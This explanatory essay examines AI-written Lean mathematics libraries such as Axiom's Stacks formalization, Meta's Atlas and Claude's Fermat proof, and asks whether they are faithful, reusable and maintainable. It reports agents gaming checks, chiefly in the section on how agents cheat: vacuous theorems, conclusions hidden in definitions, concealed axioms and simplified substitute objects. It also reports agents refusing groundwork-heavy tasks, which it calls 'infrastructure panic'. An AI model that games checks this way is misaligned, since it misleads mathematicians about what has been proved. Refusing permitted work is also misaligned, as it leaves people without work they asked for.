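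A smaller project has already had this problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon examined the code. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as done, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry code had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

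Axiom's library is about 32 times as long as Meta's and covers the subject that Nugent found missing there. Meta's experience is a good reason to ask how Axiom checked its definitions, though Axiom's library may not have the same faults. Models improved a great deal between spring and November, and Axiom trained its own.

Axiom has only partly answered this question. People have compared only the code in `StacksCore` with the book, and Hong's remarks to Mehta about taste and consistent definitions don't describe a procedure for comparing a definition with the original. If AI systems made that comparison for `StacksFrontier`, Axiom hasn't published their error rate.

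The library itself provides some evidence that its definitions are correct. A wrong definition, like a mistranslated theorem, can leave the agents with something false to prove. In a work as interconnected as the Stacks Project, a badly wrong definition of a sheaf would probably have caused failures in dozens of places. Theorems stating that two conditions are equivalent are especially good at exposing mistakes. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a set of large Lean libraries about finite groups, includes a theorem that a simple group satisfies an abstract condition if and only if it belongs to one of three families of matrix groups. The team had to construct two of the families itself. If it had constructed the wrong groups, at least one direction of the theorem would probably have failed.

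However, if nothing satisfies a definition, claims about all objects of that kind become easier to prove, and the mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove that such an object exists. Many of a textbook's existence claims are in its examples, so by leaving some examples to volunteers, Axiom also left out some of the best tests of the definitions. Volunteers who want to find mistakes should probably start with those examples.

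Axiom could also publish the results of a random check. If a person compared 300 randomly chosen definitions with the book and found no mistakes, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the definitions were wrong. At half an hour each, that would take one algebraic geometer about a month. Even 1% could mean dozens of bad definitions in a library of this size, so it would make sense to also check the few hundred definitions used by the most other results. Axiom's dependency map should make those easy to find.

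### Errors that formalization finds

Axiom's work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem shows what a more faithful approach to proofs can achieve. The theorem is a step in the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. It identifies which family a simple group belongs to from the internal structure of certain subgroups. Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to one assertion in the published proof. Axiom Math reports that its mathematicians then developed a different argument, drawing on work by Ronald Solomon from 1976, and that AxiomProver formalized the version for simple groups.

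Fortune reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption in a well-known proof by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated it but never proved it. When the economist Scott Kominers asked colleagues about the gap, they replied that Aumann surely knew the assumption held. An unproved assumption is less serious than a false one, but many later results in economics depend on the theorem he proved with it.

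Axiom found both problems because someone noticed where the written argument failed and reported it. A system designed only to produce proofs that Lean accepts could have found another route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem, much as ChatGPT did with the polynomial, and nobody would have heard about the counterexamples. Similarly, if an agent had replaced a faulty Stacks Project proof with a correct one without reporting it, the Lean library would be unaffected, but the mistake would remain in the Stacks Project itself.

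## What makes a formal library usable

A library can be correct and faithful but still be a poor starting point for new work, as Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing code was. Axiom's premise about reuse therefore needs a separate defence, which depends on what a library must offer besides true theorems.

### What later users need

The earlier examples used a home-made definition of an even number, `IsEven`. Mathlib has its own, called `Even`. Here is a proof with each of them that an even number times any natural number is even:

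```lean
import Mathlib

def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

example (m n : ℕ) (h : Even m) : Even (m * n) := h.mul_right n

example (m n : ℕ) (h : IsEven m) : IsEven (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨k * n, by rw [hk, Nat.mul_assoc]⟩
```

The first proof just applies a Mathlib lemma, `Even.mul_right`. The second has to open the definition, take out k and redo the algebra. Lemmas like `Even.mul_right` form a definition's library interface, or API. With a good interface, people can use an object without looking inside its definition. If Mathlib's maintainers change the definition of `Even`, they can repair the interface, and most proofs that rely on it will still work.

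Mathlib's definition is also more general. `IsEven` covers only natural numbers, while `Even` makes sense for anything you can add, including negative numbers and polynomials. Someone who built a theory on `IsEven` and then needed negative numbers would have to start again or transfer every theorem to a new definition. But a definition can also be too general, in which case fewer lemmas hold for it and people need extra code to apply it to the cases they care about.

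Having both definitions in one library is a problem in itself. Lean's `simp` tactic, which simplifies a goal using known lemmas, matches expressions by their form. It won't apply a lemma about `Even` to a goal about `IsEven`, even though the two mean the same thing for natural numbers. An agent that finds both has to work out how they are related before it can combine results about them.

A formal library also has to compile quickly. Lean compiles everything a file imports before it compiles the file, so slow code near the bottom of a library delays everyone who builds on it. And somebody has to keep the code working with new versions of Lean, which come out about once a month.

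### How Mathlib keeps its standards

Mathlib relies mostly on people, and every change must pass human review. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that about 30 maintainers have the final say. A larger group of reviewers advises them, much as referees advise journal editors. Lean has already checked the proofs, so reviewers consider whether the design is good, the code is in the right place and other people will understand it.

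Programs called linters handle routine checks. Mathlib and its dependencies had 53 in 2025. Many enforce formatting, but some catch design faults. One flags assumptions that a proof never uses, which can mean that the theorem is more general than its author realized. Another flags proofs that would probably break if someone added a lemma elsewhere. A third flags contributions that raise Lean's time limit for a whole file, because this tends to indicate a deeper problem.

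Keeping build times down can mean redesigning basic definitions. Mathlib used to have combined definitions for objects with both an algebraic structure and an ordering, so Lean had to search through many combinations. Splitting these definitions into separate parts made the whole library compile 6% faster. A similar change to how Mathlib handles structure-preserving functions cut the instructions needed for a full build by 19%. Neither redesign was meant to prove new theorems, so an agent whose only goal is to prove theorems would have no reason to attempt them.

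Maintaining a formal library also takes a lot of work. When Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, volunteers spent ten months converting about a million lines of code and left more than 5,000 notes about workarounds. About 1,500 of those notes remained in 2025.

All this makes Mathlib slow to grow. It has taken nine years to reach a little over two million lines, and about 1,500 proposed changes were open when Baanen and colleagues wrote. Most of the maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties. Dropping review would speed up growth but remove the main way newcomers learn to design a library.

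### The case for "sloplib"

On 4 February 2026, Buzzard asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI wrote the library instead (*sloplib*, 2026). He described a copy of Mathlib to which AI systems add whole theories from textbooks. The proofs are ten times too long and the code is full of needless definitions with no interface, but the main theorems are fully proved. AI systems also maintain the code, and there is enough money to keep them running. He asked how such a library would collapse, "if it collapses at all".

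Buzzard wasn't proposing to build it and expected the idea to be rejected, but he had a serious argument for it. AI systems were already solving some of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean, but they couldn't attempt problems in the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, because nobody had written the definitions needed to state them. Buzzard guessed that Lean lacked about 1,000 of the definitions needed to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. Adding them to Mathlib would take at least several years, while adding them to a sloppy library might take only months. Even a tool that could only confirm that a paper's main theorems are true would be very useful to mathematicians.

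The next day Justin Asher, another participant, suggested with a smile that they autoformalize the Stacks Project. Nine months later, Axiom announced that it had done so.

### Cost and compounding

Anne Baanen raised the problem of computing power. Mathlib already used ten dedicated machines for its builds, and a library of bloated files would need many more. Buzzard answered that there was a huge amount of money in the field. Alex Kontorovich thought AI could also clean up the code it wrote, with one agent shortening proofs, another improving the structure and a third moving each result to the right file.

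Bryan Wang worried that the library would no longer fit on an ordinary mathematician's computer. This has happened with some projects, as Buzzard found with Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Companies will be the only ones to extend code that nobody else can compile.

Joseph Myers turned the worry about size into a calculation. If AI-written code is ten times too long, it is probably too long in several ways at once. Each proof has ten times as many lines as it needs, there are ten times as many lemmas, and whole groups of lemmas appear in ten slightly different versions. For a small theory that should consist of ten lemmas with ten-line proofs, the numbers would be:

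| What is too long | Well-written code | Bloated code |
|---|---|---|
| Each proof | 10 lines | 100 lines |
| The set of lemmas | 10 lemmas, 100 lines in total | 100 lemmas, 10,000 lines in total |
| The number of versions | 1 version, 100 lines in total | 10 versions, 100,000 lines in total |

The result is 1,000 times too long. With n levels the factor is 10^n, so no budget could keep up for long.

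The argument works only if each level multiplies the one below it. Citing a theorem doesn't do that, because the later proof refers to the theorem by name instead of repeating its proof. If twenty theorems each depend on the one before, and every proof is ten times too long, the whole chain is only ten times too long. The excess length multiplies when agents rebuild something they could have imported. The argument also requires the factor to stay at ten. If cleaning agents got it down to two at each level, three levels would make the code eight times too long, which is wasteful but manageable.

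We can test the argument roughly on Axiom's library, which has about 2,090 lines of Lean for each page of the book. If that were 1,000 times too long, a good version would need about two lines per page, which is absurd. A factor of 100 would leave about 21 lines, fewer than there are on most pages of the book. A factor of ten would leave about 209, which is plausible. So Axiom's code may well be bloated, but not to the degree that Myers feared.

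Terence Tao offered the Equational Theories Project as an example of a sloplib that works. It settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Computers found almost all of the proofs, and very few gave anyone any insight. The participants formalized only about 600,000 of the results in Lean, since the rest follow by chaining those together. Its success fits the point about copying, because the project is enormous but shallow, with thousands of laws of the same simple kind and hardly any new definitions for later results to depend on. The Stacks Project is very deep, so the example gives Axiom little reassurance.

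### Definitions and confused agents

Chris Henson argued that people can leave proofs to AI but still have to judge whether a definition is the right one. Buzzard agreed that people would need to check the important definitions but thought this wouldn't take long. Henson disagreed, having spent a lot of effort checking definitions that AI had helped write. Michael Rothgang added that in differential geometry, finding the right Lean definitions is the hardest part of the work.

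As a test, Buzzard suggested defining a connected reductive group, a basic object in the Langlands programme. The first decision is whether to treat it as a geometric object or a purely algebraic one. Brian Conrad, an expert whom Buzzard had consulted, listed about half a dozen ways to define one of the notions involved, most of them equivalent in general and some convenient only in special cases. A cheap version of Claude produced a definition that left out the difficult condition. Buzzard concluded that AI was clearly "not yet ready for this", and recalled that people had needed three attempts to get schemes right in Lean.

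Kontorovich passed on a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks mathematics is robust. If an AI system gets a definition wrong, he expects later work to run into trouble and the system to go back and fix it, as mathematicians do. This is a good answer for definitions that make later proofs harder, but a weaker one for definitions that are too narrow or awkward, because an agent can always write a second definition. Nothing then forces it to correct the first, and the library fills up with unnecessary definitions.

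Martin Dvořák proposed avoiding the problem by banning new definitions, so that AI could only add theorems about objects already in Mathlib. Jireh Loreaux, who had left research on operator algebras to work on formalization, replied that you can't get very far like that. Such a ban would have ruled out the Stacks Project.

Clutter could also make the agents worse. Matthew Ballard pointed out that AI systems work best with short, relevant material, which is harder to provide when proofs are giant. Alex Meiburg predicted that agents given careless definitions would write more of them, and that the damage would compound from one agent to the next. Rémy Degenne asked how much of its skill at proving theorems AI would keep if it also wrote the definitions, since its successes so far had mostly relied on Mathlib's carefully designed interfaces.

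Asher expected better tools to remove most of these bottlenecks within about a year. The models have improved a great deal since February, so a failed attempt from that month is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Degenne's question matters most for Axiom, because its agents had to build on definitions that other agents had just written.

### Contributors and private copies

Chris Birkbeck thought a sloplib could harm Mathlib by discouraging people from contributing. If a theorem is already in the sloppy library, few people will bother to formalize it properly, and those who do may get no credit because AI "already did it". Filippo Nuccio was more worried about losing knowledge. Hundreds of people have learned to build a formal library by struggling to meet Mathlib's standards, and if they stop, it will be hard to train anyone to replace them. Patrick Massot objected to the whole idea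 because for many mathematicians the point of the work is the pleasure of understanding something together.

Wang answered the point about credit by comparing sloplib with the likely alternative. People will use AI to formalize mathematics anyway, and if they leave the results scattered across abandoned repositories, they will discourage others without producing anything reusable. A shared library would at least keep the pieces compatible. Shreyas Srinivas replied that a central library works only if somebody enforces standards, and that otherwise its name just makes the code seem more credible than it is. Srinivas seems right, since putting five definitions of a sheaf in the same repository doesn't make them work together.

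Wang predicted that a sloplib would fail for commercial reasons. AI companies wouldn't cooperate as Mathlib's contributors do, and each would end up with a private copy, especially if it was close to solving a famous problem. Some evidence supports this. Scientific American quotes the Dutch mathematician Jim Portegies complaining that commercial interest leads people working on AI proofs to "retreat behind closed doors". Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish a journal paper on the methods behind AlphaProof, its system for competition problems.

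Axiom put its library online and asked outsiders to help with it, which counts against the prediction. But a company can release a library and still keep a better version for itself.

### An expert reviews AI-written code

Most of the debate was about what might happen, but in spring 2026 Ilin and Nugent gave an agent a real theorem to formalize and had an expert review its code as if it were meant for a library (*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, 2026).

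They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is about cohomology. Cohomology measures what stops local pieces of a sheaf from fitting together, and it comes in numbered degrees. The theorem is that on a Noetherian space of dimension d, the cohomology is zero in every degree above d. If such a space has dimension 2, for example, its cohomology is zero in degrees 3 and higher.

The experiment had four stages:

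1. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent couldn't make the theorem easier by redefining its terms. They gave Claude Code the proof from Robin Hartshorne's standard textbook and told it to follow that.
2. After nine days of work the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. Ilin and Nugent call this state A.
3. One of them, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing it. Claude and OpenAI's Codex then worked through the resulting checklist for about two weeks.
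4. The same expert reviewed the new version, state B.

The proof was impressive. Its structure was what an expert would expect, and Ilin and Nugent note that no AI system could have produced it a year earlier. The definitions were much worse. The agent wrote 62 of its own, and the reviewer thought only one was well done. That one concerned closed subsets of a space, and Mathlib already had the matching construction for open subsets, so the agent had probably copied a good design.

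Some of the other 61 were pointless. One merely gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which stops `simp` from recognizing it. Another, called `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, duplicated Mathlib's `sheafSections`, and most of the words in its name had nothing to do with it. A more serious fault was lack of generality. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups, because the proof needed nothing else. Anyone who wanted the same notion for sheaves of rings would have to start again.

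The agents were good at making specific changes. They renamed files and removed an unnecessary assumption from several theorems when the reviewer pointed it out. The reviewer also asked them to look for similar improvements themselves, but they found almost none. The definitions were no better in state B than in state A.

The agents' work on interfaces was mixed. In state A, proofs about cohomology repeatedly unfolded Mathlib's definition instead of using lemmas about it. When the reviewer asked for a proper interface, the agents produced a file of almost 800 lines. This made later proofs cleaner, but the agents had added another lemma whenever a proof needed one, where a person would have looked for a small set of important properties. They did much better with dimension, a simpler notion.

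Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to how easily an agent can tell when it has finished. It can check that an old name no longer appears anywhere, but it can't test whether a definition will suit a theorem nobody has thought of yet.

A person can sometimes supply such a test. In an earlier episode, the agent kept raising Lean's time limits to get slow proofs through, at one point to 64 times the default. A researcher told it to make everything compile within the default limit. The number of gaps in the proof rose from 3 to 24, but the agent then split the long proofs into smaller lemmas and ended up with better code.

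The study has clear limits. It covers a single theorem, the reviewer was one of the two researchers, and they used ordinary coding agents without an elaborate system around them. It also judged the code by Mathlib's standards, which are meant for human readers. Ilin and Nugent accept that an agent could search through many overly specific lemmas and still find something useful. But they estimate that their use of Claude would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, including about $10,000 for rereading files and other stored context. That bill would be much larger if an agent had to read ten times as much code to find a lemma.

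### Two kinds of AI library

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had come up with a possible middle way in late 2025. They would keep AI-written mathematics apart from Mathlib, in a library called "merely true", and promise nothing about its quality. They hadn't launched it by the time of Buzzard's question. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, quotes the proposed rules:

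- Nobody reviews contributions. The library accepts them automatically if they compile without a `sorry` or an added axiom.
- A person approves each contributor's account, which must belong to an identifiable individual, laboratory or company.
- Anyone with an account may shorten, reorganize or delete existing code.
- Whenever Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the maintainers delete every file that no longer compiles. Agents can repair the files and put them back.

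Floris van Doorn, who was otherwise sceptical of sloplib, thought the deletion rule was the cleverest part. Most AI-written proofs would disappear at the first update, and people could learn from the ones that survived. The deleted files would also be good tests for AI tools that repair code. thequantummilkman would rather replace each broken proof with a `sorry`, since large parts of the library could otherwise disappear at each update.

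The rule makes sense for a collection of separate results, which is what van Doorn expected. It would not suit something like the Stacks Project. If an update broke the file that defines schemes, every file that imports it would also stop compiling, and the rule would require the maintainers to delete most of the library because of one error.

Tau Ceti, a newer library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating, is much stricter. AI systems write all the mathematics, but mathematicians draw up and review the roadmaps for what to build. AI systems also review the code, using written criteria for generality, interfaces, duplication and empty definitions. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions, and a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib every hour. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, and the project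 hopes that its larger contributors will eventually pay for the reviews.

Tau Ceti therefore keeps people in charge of the large decisions that the agents in Ilin and Nugent's study made badly. It still relies on AI reviewers to notice poor definitions. The study gives some reason to doubt that they can, although it didn't test agents with detailed criteria.

A third library, Lean Pool, gathers finished projects instead of building one connected theory. According to Reservoir, it replaces human review with linters and AI judgement, and in July had 129 projects and about 900,000 lines.

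### Who will look after Axiom's library?

Like sloplib's critics, Hong thinks early definitions matter most because so much later work depends on them, and warned Mehta about "bad engineering choices in the beginning." Hong and the critics disagree about whether agents can make those choices well. Hong believes Axiom's agents have learned taste, but the agents in the case study got 61 of 62 definitions wrong.

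Axiom's agents had an advantage over the agent in the case study, which had to invent supporting notions that Hartshorne's proof takes for granted, and did so badly. The human-written Stacks Project already defines most of these notions, and it follows many definitions with the basic lemmas that a good interface needs. Axiom's agents must still have added many helper definitions of their own, and those are the ones to worry about. The Stacks Project includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, so an expert could give Axiom's version the same kind of review.

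Even a well-designed library needs people to maintain it. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, lists build systems, dependency graphs and code review among the things that large formalizations need. Axiom has four maintainers for a library about seven times the size of Mathlib, which has about 30 maintainers. Axiom hopes Mathlib will eventually take over some of the code, but at 3,000 lines per contribution, 16 million lines would make more than 5,300 contributions, over three times Mathlib's backlog in 2025.

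Agents could do much of the routine updating, but someone has to pay for them. In their remarks to Mehta, Hong and Swaminathan don't say who will. Axiom can presumably afford it now, but it is a startup whose investors care mainly about software, and it could lose interest in algebraic geometry. If it stopped updating the library, the proofs would remain valid for the versions of Lean and Mathlib that it last used. But a researcher who needed both the Stacks library and something recent from Mathlib would be unable to use them together.

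An open licence would reduce this risk by letting others copy the library and continue developing it. Mathlib and Tau Ceti use the Apache licence, which lets anyone do this, including rival companies. But a licence doesn't provide the money or people to do that work. De Moura's slides, *Lean*, describe the Lean FRO as a 20-engineer nonprofit that no single company controls. A similar arrangement would suit a library meant to be a foundation for everyone's agents, because Axiom's competitors have little reason to build on code whose future depends on Axiom.

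## Whether AI agents can build on AI-written libraries

The best evidence that a library is reusable is that somebody has reused it. There are three tests of this, and each is harder to pass than the one before:

- Reuse within the project: the agents that write a library use its lemmas in later proofs.
- Reuse within the company: the same company uses the finished library for something new.
- Outside reuse: other people, or their agents, import the library for their own work.

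Agents in the same project can tailor a lemma to the proof that needs it, and rewrite it if it doesn't fit. A company that returns to its library later has to take most lemmas as they are, but it still knows the code and owns the computers to run it. Outsiders have neither advantage, yet they constantly build on Mathlib, which every AI project described here imports.

### One textbook, 30,000 agents

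*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Meta formalized a graduate textbook in a week. The book, by Darij Grinberg, has more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to solve counting problems. It suited the experiment because it includes proofs of nearly everything it uses, and Mathlib lacked most of its contents. The agents formalized all 340 definitions and theorems that the researchers chose as targets. The result has about 5,900 declarations and 130,000 lines, or about 260 lines per page. That is an eighth of the figure for Axiom's library, though combinatorics is a much less abstract subject.

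About 30,000 agents took part, all running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Some wrote the definitions and statements for a chapter, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and others filled in the proofs. An agent that got stuck could add the problem to a shared list for others to work on. Every change needed approval from two reviewing agents, one that compared it with the book and one that judged code quality. Nearly half of the agents only reviewed changes.

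The total cost was roughly $100,000, or $300 per target. Most of it paid for text that agents read; the text they wrote cost only about $14,000. Around half of the reading was by agents that the researchers had to abandon when the system failed or restarted. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore expected the same method to become three to ten times cheaper even without better models.

The agents reused one another's work, but not always when they should have. Three chapters needed N-partitions, which are lists of N whole numbers in decreasing order, with repeats allowed. Agents defined them separately for each chapter. After someone noticed, an agent wrote a shared definition, and two chapters switched to it. The third already had 8,000 lines that depended on its own definition, so the agents proved the two definitions equivalent and kept both.

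The agents had worse trouble with the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing the numbers in a table that the book takes five pages to define. Suppose a row contains 1, 2, 2 and we may change all three entries. The rule swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s and keeps the row in order, so the row becomes 1, 1, 2. The agents wrote two definitions, both wrong. One changed the rightmost surplus 2 instead of the leftmost, which would turn our row into 1, 2, 1. The other flipped every entry it could, regardless of the counts.

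Agents then proved whatever lemmas held for the broken definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples, but they didn't work out how to repair the definitions. This partly matches what Christian Szegedy predicted in the sloplib debate, since later work did expose the bad definitions, but the agents didn't fix them on their own. Gloeckle and colleagues think their prompts may have contributed by emphasizing progress on proofs. The researchers paused the run several times to have separate agents report on what was blocking the remaining targets.

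They also found it hard to decide how much freedom to give the agents. Agents kept working under loose rules but duplicated code, while strict rules made them "LLM bureaucrats" who carefully documented why a distant problem prevented them from doing anything. The researchers recommend starting with loose rules and tightening them as the project nears completion.

### Twenty-six textbooks in isolation

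Two months later, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presented Atlas, the 26-textbook collection that Lean users criticized. A central agent reads each book and makes a graph of tasks, in which each theorem comes after the definitions it uses. When a worker agent fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes a guide that the next worker must read. After each successful change, a supervising agent rechecks the affected targets.

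This feedback made a large difference. With a fixed budget on one small book, the full system completed 77% of the targets. It completed 51% without the supervising agent and 57% without the guides. The choice of model also mattered. With twice that budget on the same book, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%.

Across all 26 books, the agents formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%, and finished none of the books. They did best on real analysis, at 99%, because Mathlib already covers it well. They did worst on representations of Lie groups, at 40%, even though that book used a quarter of the project's computing. Each statement they completed there took about 180 times as much computing as one in real analysis. Most of the missing statements need mathematics that neither Mathlib nor the textbook develops in detail, so a better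 library would help most with these.

Three AI judges scored each statement from 0 to 5. One judged whether the Lean statement matched the book, one whether the proof was genuine, and one whether the code followed Mathlib's conventions. A statement needed at least 3 from every judge to pass. To discourage generous marking, the instructions capped the first judge's score at 2 if that judge called a discrepancy "significant" or "notable" in its explanation.

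But a statement could pass without a complete proof. If it depended on another target whose proof contained a `sorry`, only the other target failed. The rules also let agents add an axiom for any result the book states without proof. These rules are a reasonable way to measure progress and avoid counting one gap many times, but they are less helpful to someone who wants to import a theorem and would have to trace its axioms first.

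Rammal and colleagues also had human experts review one book, Richard Stanley's lecture notes on algebraic combinatorics. The experts approved most of it and noticed that the agents had corrected a false theorem, which stated that certain numbers of absolute value 1 must have some power equal to 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample to the original, and the Lean version includes the missing assumption.

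The two hardest theorems, however, relied on axioms that the agents had added, and the definition of an eigenvector didn't exclude the zero vector, which satisfies the equation for every number. The AI judges had passed 37 of the book's 39 targets, and the researchers took the human review as a reason to trust the judges. The review is too little evidence for that, because this book is one of the shortest and the agents did unusually well on it. The errors that Jack McCarthy found in another of the books give reason to doubt the judges.

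### How agents cheat

Some of the bad code in Atlas came from agents getting around the rules. The instructions to the agents include this example of what not to do:

```lean
theorem bezout_theorem : True := by trivial
```

The code has the name of a real theorem, but its statement is just "true". A reviewer would spot that at once. It's easier to miss a theorem that an agent has hidden inside a definition. Suppose a textbook proves that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and an agent writes:

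```lean
import Mathlib

structure BigPrime where
  p : ℕ
  prime : p.Prime
  big : 2 < p
  odd : Odd p

theorem BigPrime.is_odd (q : BigPrime) : Odd q.p := q.odd
```

The last condition in the definition requires a `BigPrime` to be odd, so the proof only has to use that condition. The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, and plenty of numbers satisfy this definition, unlike the one for lonely primes. But the theorem is useless, because to apply it to 7, you would first have to show that 7 is a `BigPrime`, which includes proving that it's odd.

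Meta's system automatically flags proofs that merely return an assumption or extract a condition from a definition. It also flags definitions that the project never applies to an actual object. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but some workers responded by hiding axioms more subtly.

The most damaging trick for anyone building on the library was to replace a complicated object, such as a manifold or a scheme, with a much simpler one, so that everything that used the object was about the wrong thing. Other agents were more honest but no more useful, because they either refused to start tasks that needed a lot of missing groundwork, which Rammal and colleagues call "infrastructure panic", or kept retrying the same failed proof.

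An agent that could import the missing groundwork would have less reason to panic or invent a substitute. This supports Axiom's plan, provided the groundwork is sound.

### Meta's own reuse

Atlas wasn't designed to reuse its own results from one book to the next. Each book is a separate Lean project that depends on Mathlib but not on the other 25. Three of the books are number theory courses by Andrew Sutherland, so agents probably wrote some of the same definitions more than once.

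Atlas didn't build on Meta's first textbook formalization either. Grinberg's book and Stanley's notes both cover q-binomial coefficients, a generalization of the numbers in Pascal's triangle. Meta's agents formalized these coefficients in March, then defined them again for Atlas.

Atlas has been reused within the company at least once. Slides for a June talk, also called *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, report that material from the library helped solve an open problem in Lean's official evaluation set. "Open" probably means only that nobody had submitted a Lean proof, because the problem's name, `fourier_dirichlet_fejer`, refers to classical results about Fourier series. Still, the problem came from outside Atlas, so the library was useful for something its agents hadn't been asked to do, though one success isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

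### Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 27 times as long as Atlas and is a single connected argument. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Claude followed a simplified version from the same period.

The first attempts failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia group that built the platform Anthropic turned to next, the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Prove2Me made it easier for them to build on one another's results in several ways:

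- It keeps a graph of theorem statements, so an agent can see what to try next and which results depend on it.
- It describes every theorem in ordinary language, so an agent can search for a result instead of proving it again.
- It stores statements and proofs in different files, so an agent can use a theorem without waiting for Lean to compile its proof.

Axiom's library has something similar to the descriptions, because its tags lead to the human-written text of each result.

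Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* contains a timeline and excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Before working on a statement, agents usually had others check that it was true, which caught several false ones early. They also checked one another's plans. When one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that was expected to take months. The estimates were often far too pessimistic. On the fifth morning, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening.

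People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents built on human work by importing Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, including the one Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,511 of them (97%) in the final proof. Meta's agents did much worse, leaving stray proofs of results that nobody had asked for. But a lemma counts as used if even one later proof cites it, so the 97% figure doesn't mean that each theorem was widely useful. The proof files also contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, roughly 18 for every theorem. These are kept in individual files rather than in the shared graph, so different agents may well have proved the same small fact many times. If we include them, the code has about 23 lines per result instead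 of 430, which is much closer to Mathlib's figure.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the run cost. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies the six billion tokens (short pieces of text) that the agents wrote by the price of a comparable model and gets $300,000. That estimate leaves out everything the agents read. If reading accounted for the same share of the cost as in Meta's textbook project, the total would be about $2 million at list prices, or 16 cents a line, compared with the roughly 77 cents a line that Meta paid. Anthropic's costs would be lower than list prices. Either way, the cost is comparable to the £1 million that Buzzard received to work on the same theorem for five years.

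Smaller projects can be far cheaper. Anthropic reports that researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, the result that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

After examining the Fermat proof, Buzzard concluded that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon" and pointed out that the proof has many layers. Those layers are strong evidence of reuse within the project, because an argument this deep would have failed if the agents couldn't rely on theorems that other agents had proved days earlier. The proof also shows that AI can keep proving theorems when it has to write the definitions too, as Rémy Degenne had asked, at least when the agents have a good plan and a detailed human proof to follow.

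Outsiders would have a harder time building on the code. Claude proved the deep theorems only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Mazur's theorem, for instance, lists all the possible groups of finite-order rational points on an elliptic curve, and someone who wanted the whole list would have to extend Claude's version. The code is also about six times the length of Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile.

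For now, AI-written mathematics can't go into Mathlib. The Next Web reports that Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and that its human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what people submit is poor. Mathlib already has around 3,000 proposed changes open, about twice as many as in 2025.

### An integrated library and an archive

According to Lean FRO, Tau Ceti, the AI-written library with human-made roadmaps, launched in July 2026. The subjects of the roadmaps include reductive algebraic groups, which Buzzard used for his test in February. The roadmaps are written mostly in ordinary language, with a little Lean, so mathematicians can settle some of the important design questions before an agent starts.

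Tau Ceti has several rules that encourage agents to reuse code. A contribution can depend only on code that has already passed review. Contributors can register what they plan to work on, and other people's agents then leave it alone. The AI reviewers also check for faulty translations and for difficulties that an agent has merely moved elsewhere. The project is also comparing pairs of reviews, using human and AI judges, to find out which instructions work best.

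Its organizers admit that AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy". They hope trust will grow as agents prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other subjects. Meta's experience with the Bender–Knuth involution suggests that this can work only if somebody follows up when later proofs fail.

Lean Pool, the archive of finished projects, has much looser requirements for contributors. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created it at a hackathon. According to Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, it accepts both human-written and AI-written projects. Each must work with a recent version of Mathlib and contain no `sorry` or extra axioms. The AI review also considers whether the project is suitable and significant.

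This lets the archive grow quickly. Since July, Lean Pool has grown from 129 projects to 406, and from 900,000 lines to almost 15 million. The new projects average about 50,000 lines, compared with 7,000 for the old ones, so a few very large projects may account for much of the growth. An archive like this keeps good work from disappearing, but two projects in it can define the same object differently, and nobody has to reconcile them.

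The table compares all these projects with Axiom's.

| Project | Size | Integrated or separate | Who checks the definitions | Open | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook | 130,000 lines | Integrated | AI reviewers, with some human spot checks | Yes | None |
| Atlas | 484,000 lines | 26 separate projects | AI judges, and people for one book | Yes | One evaluation problem, at Meta |
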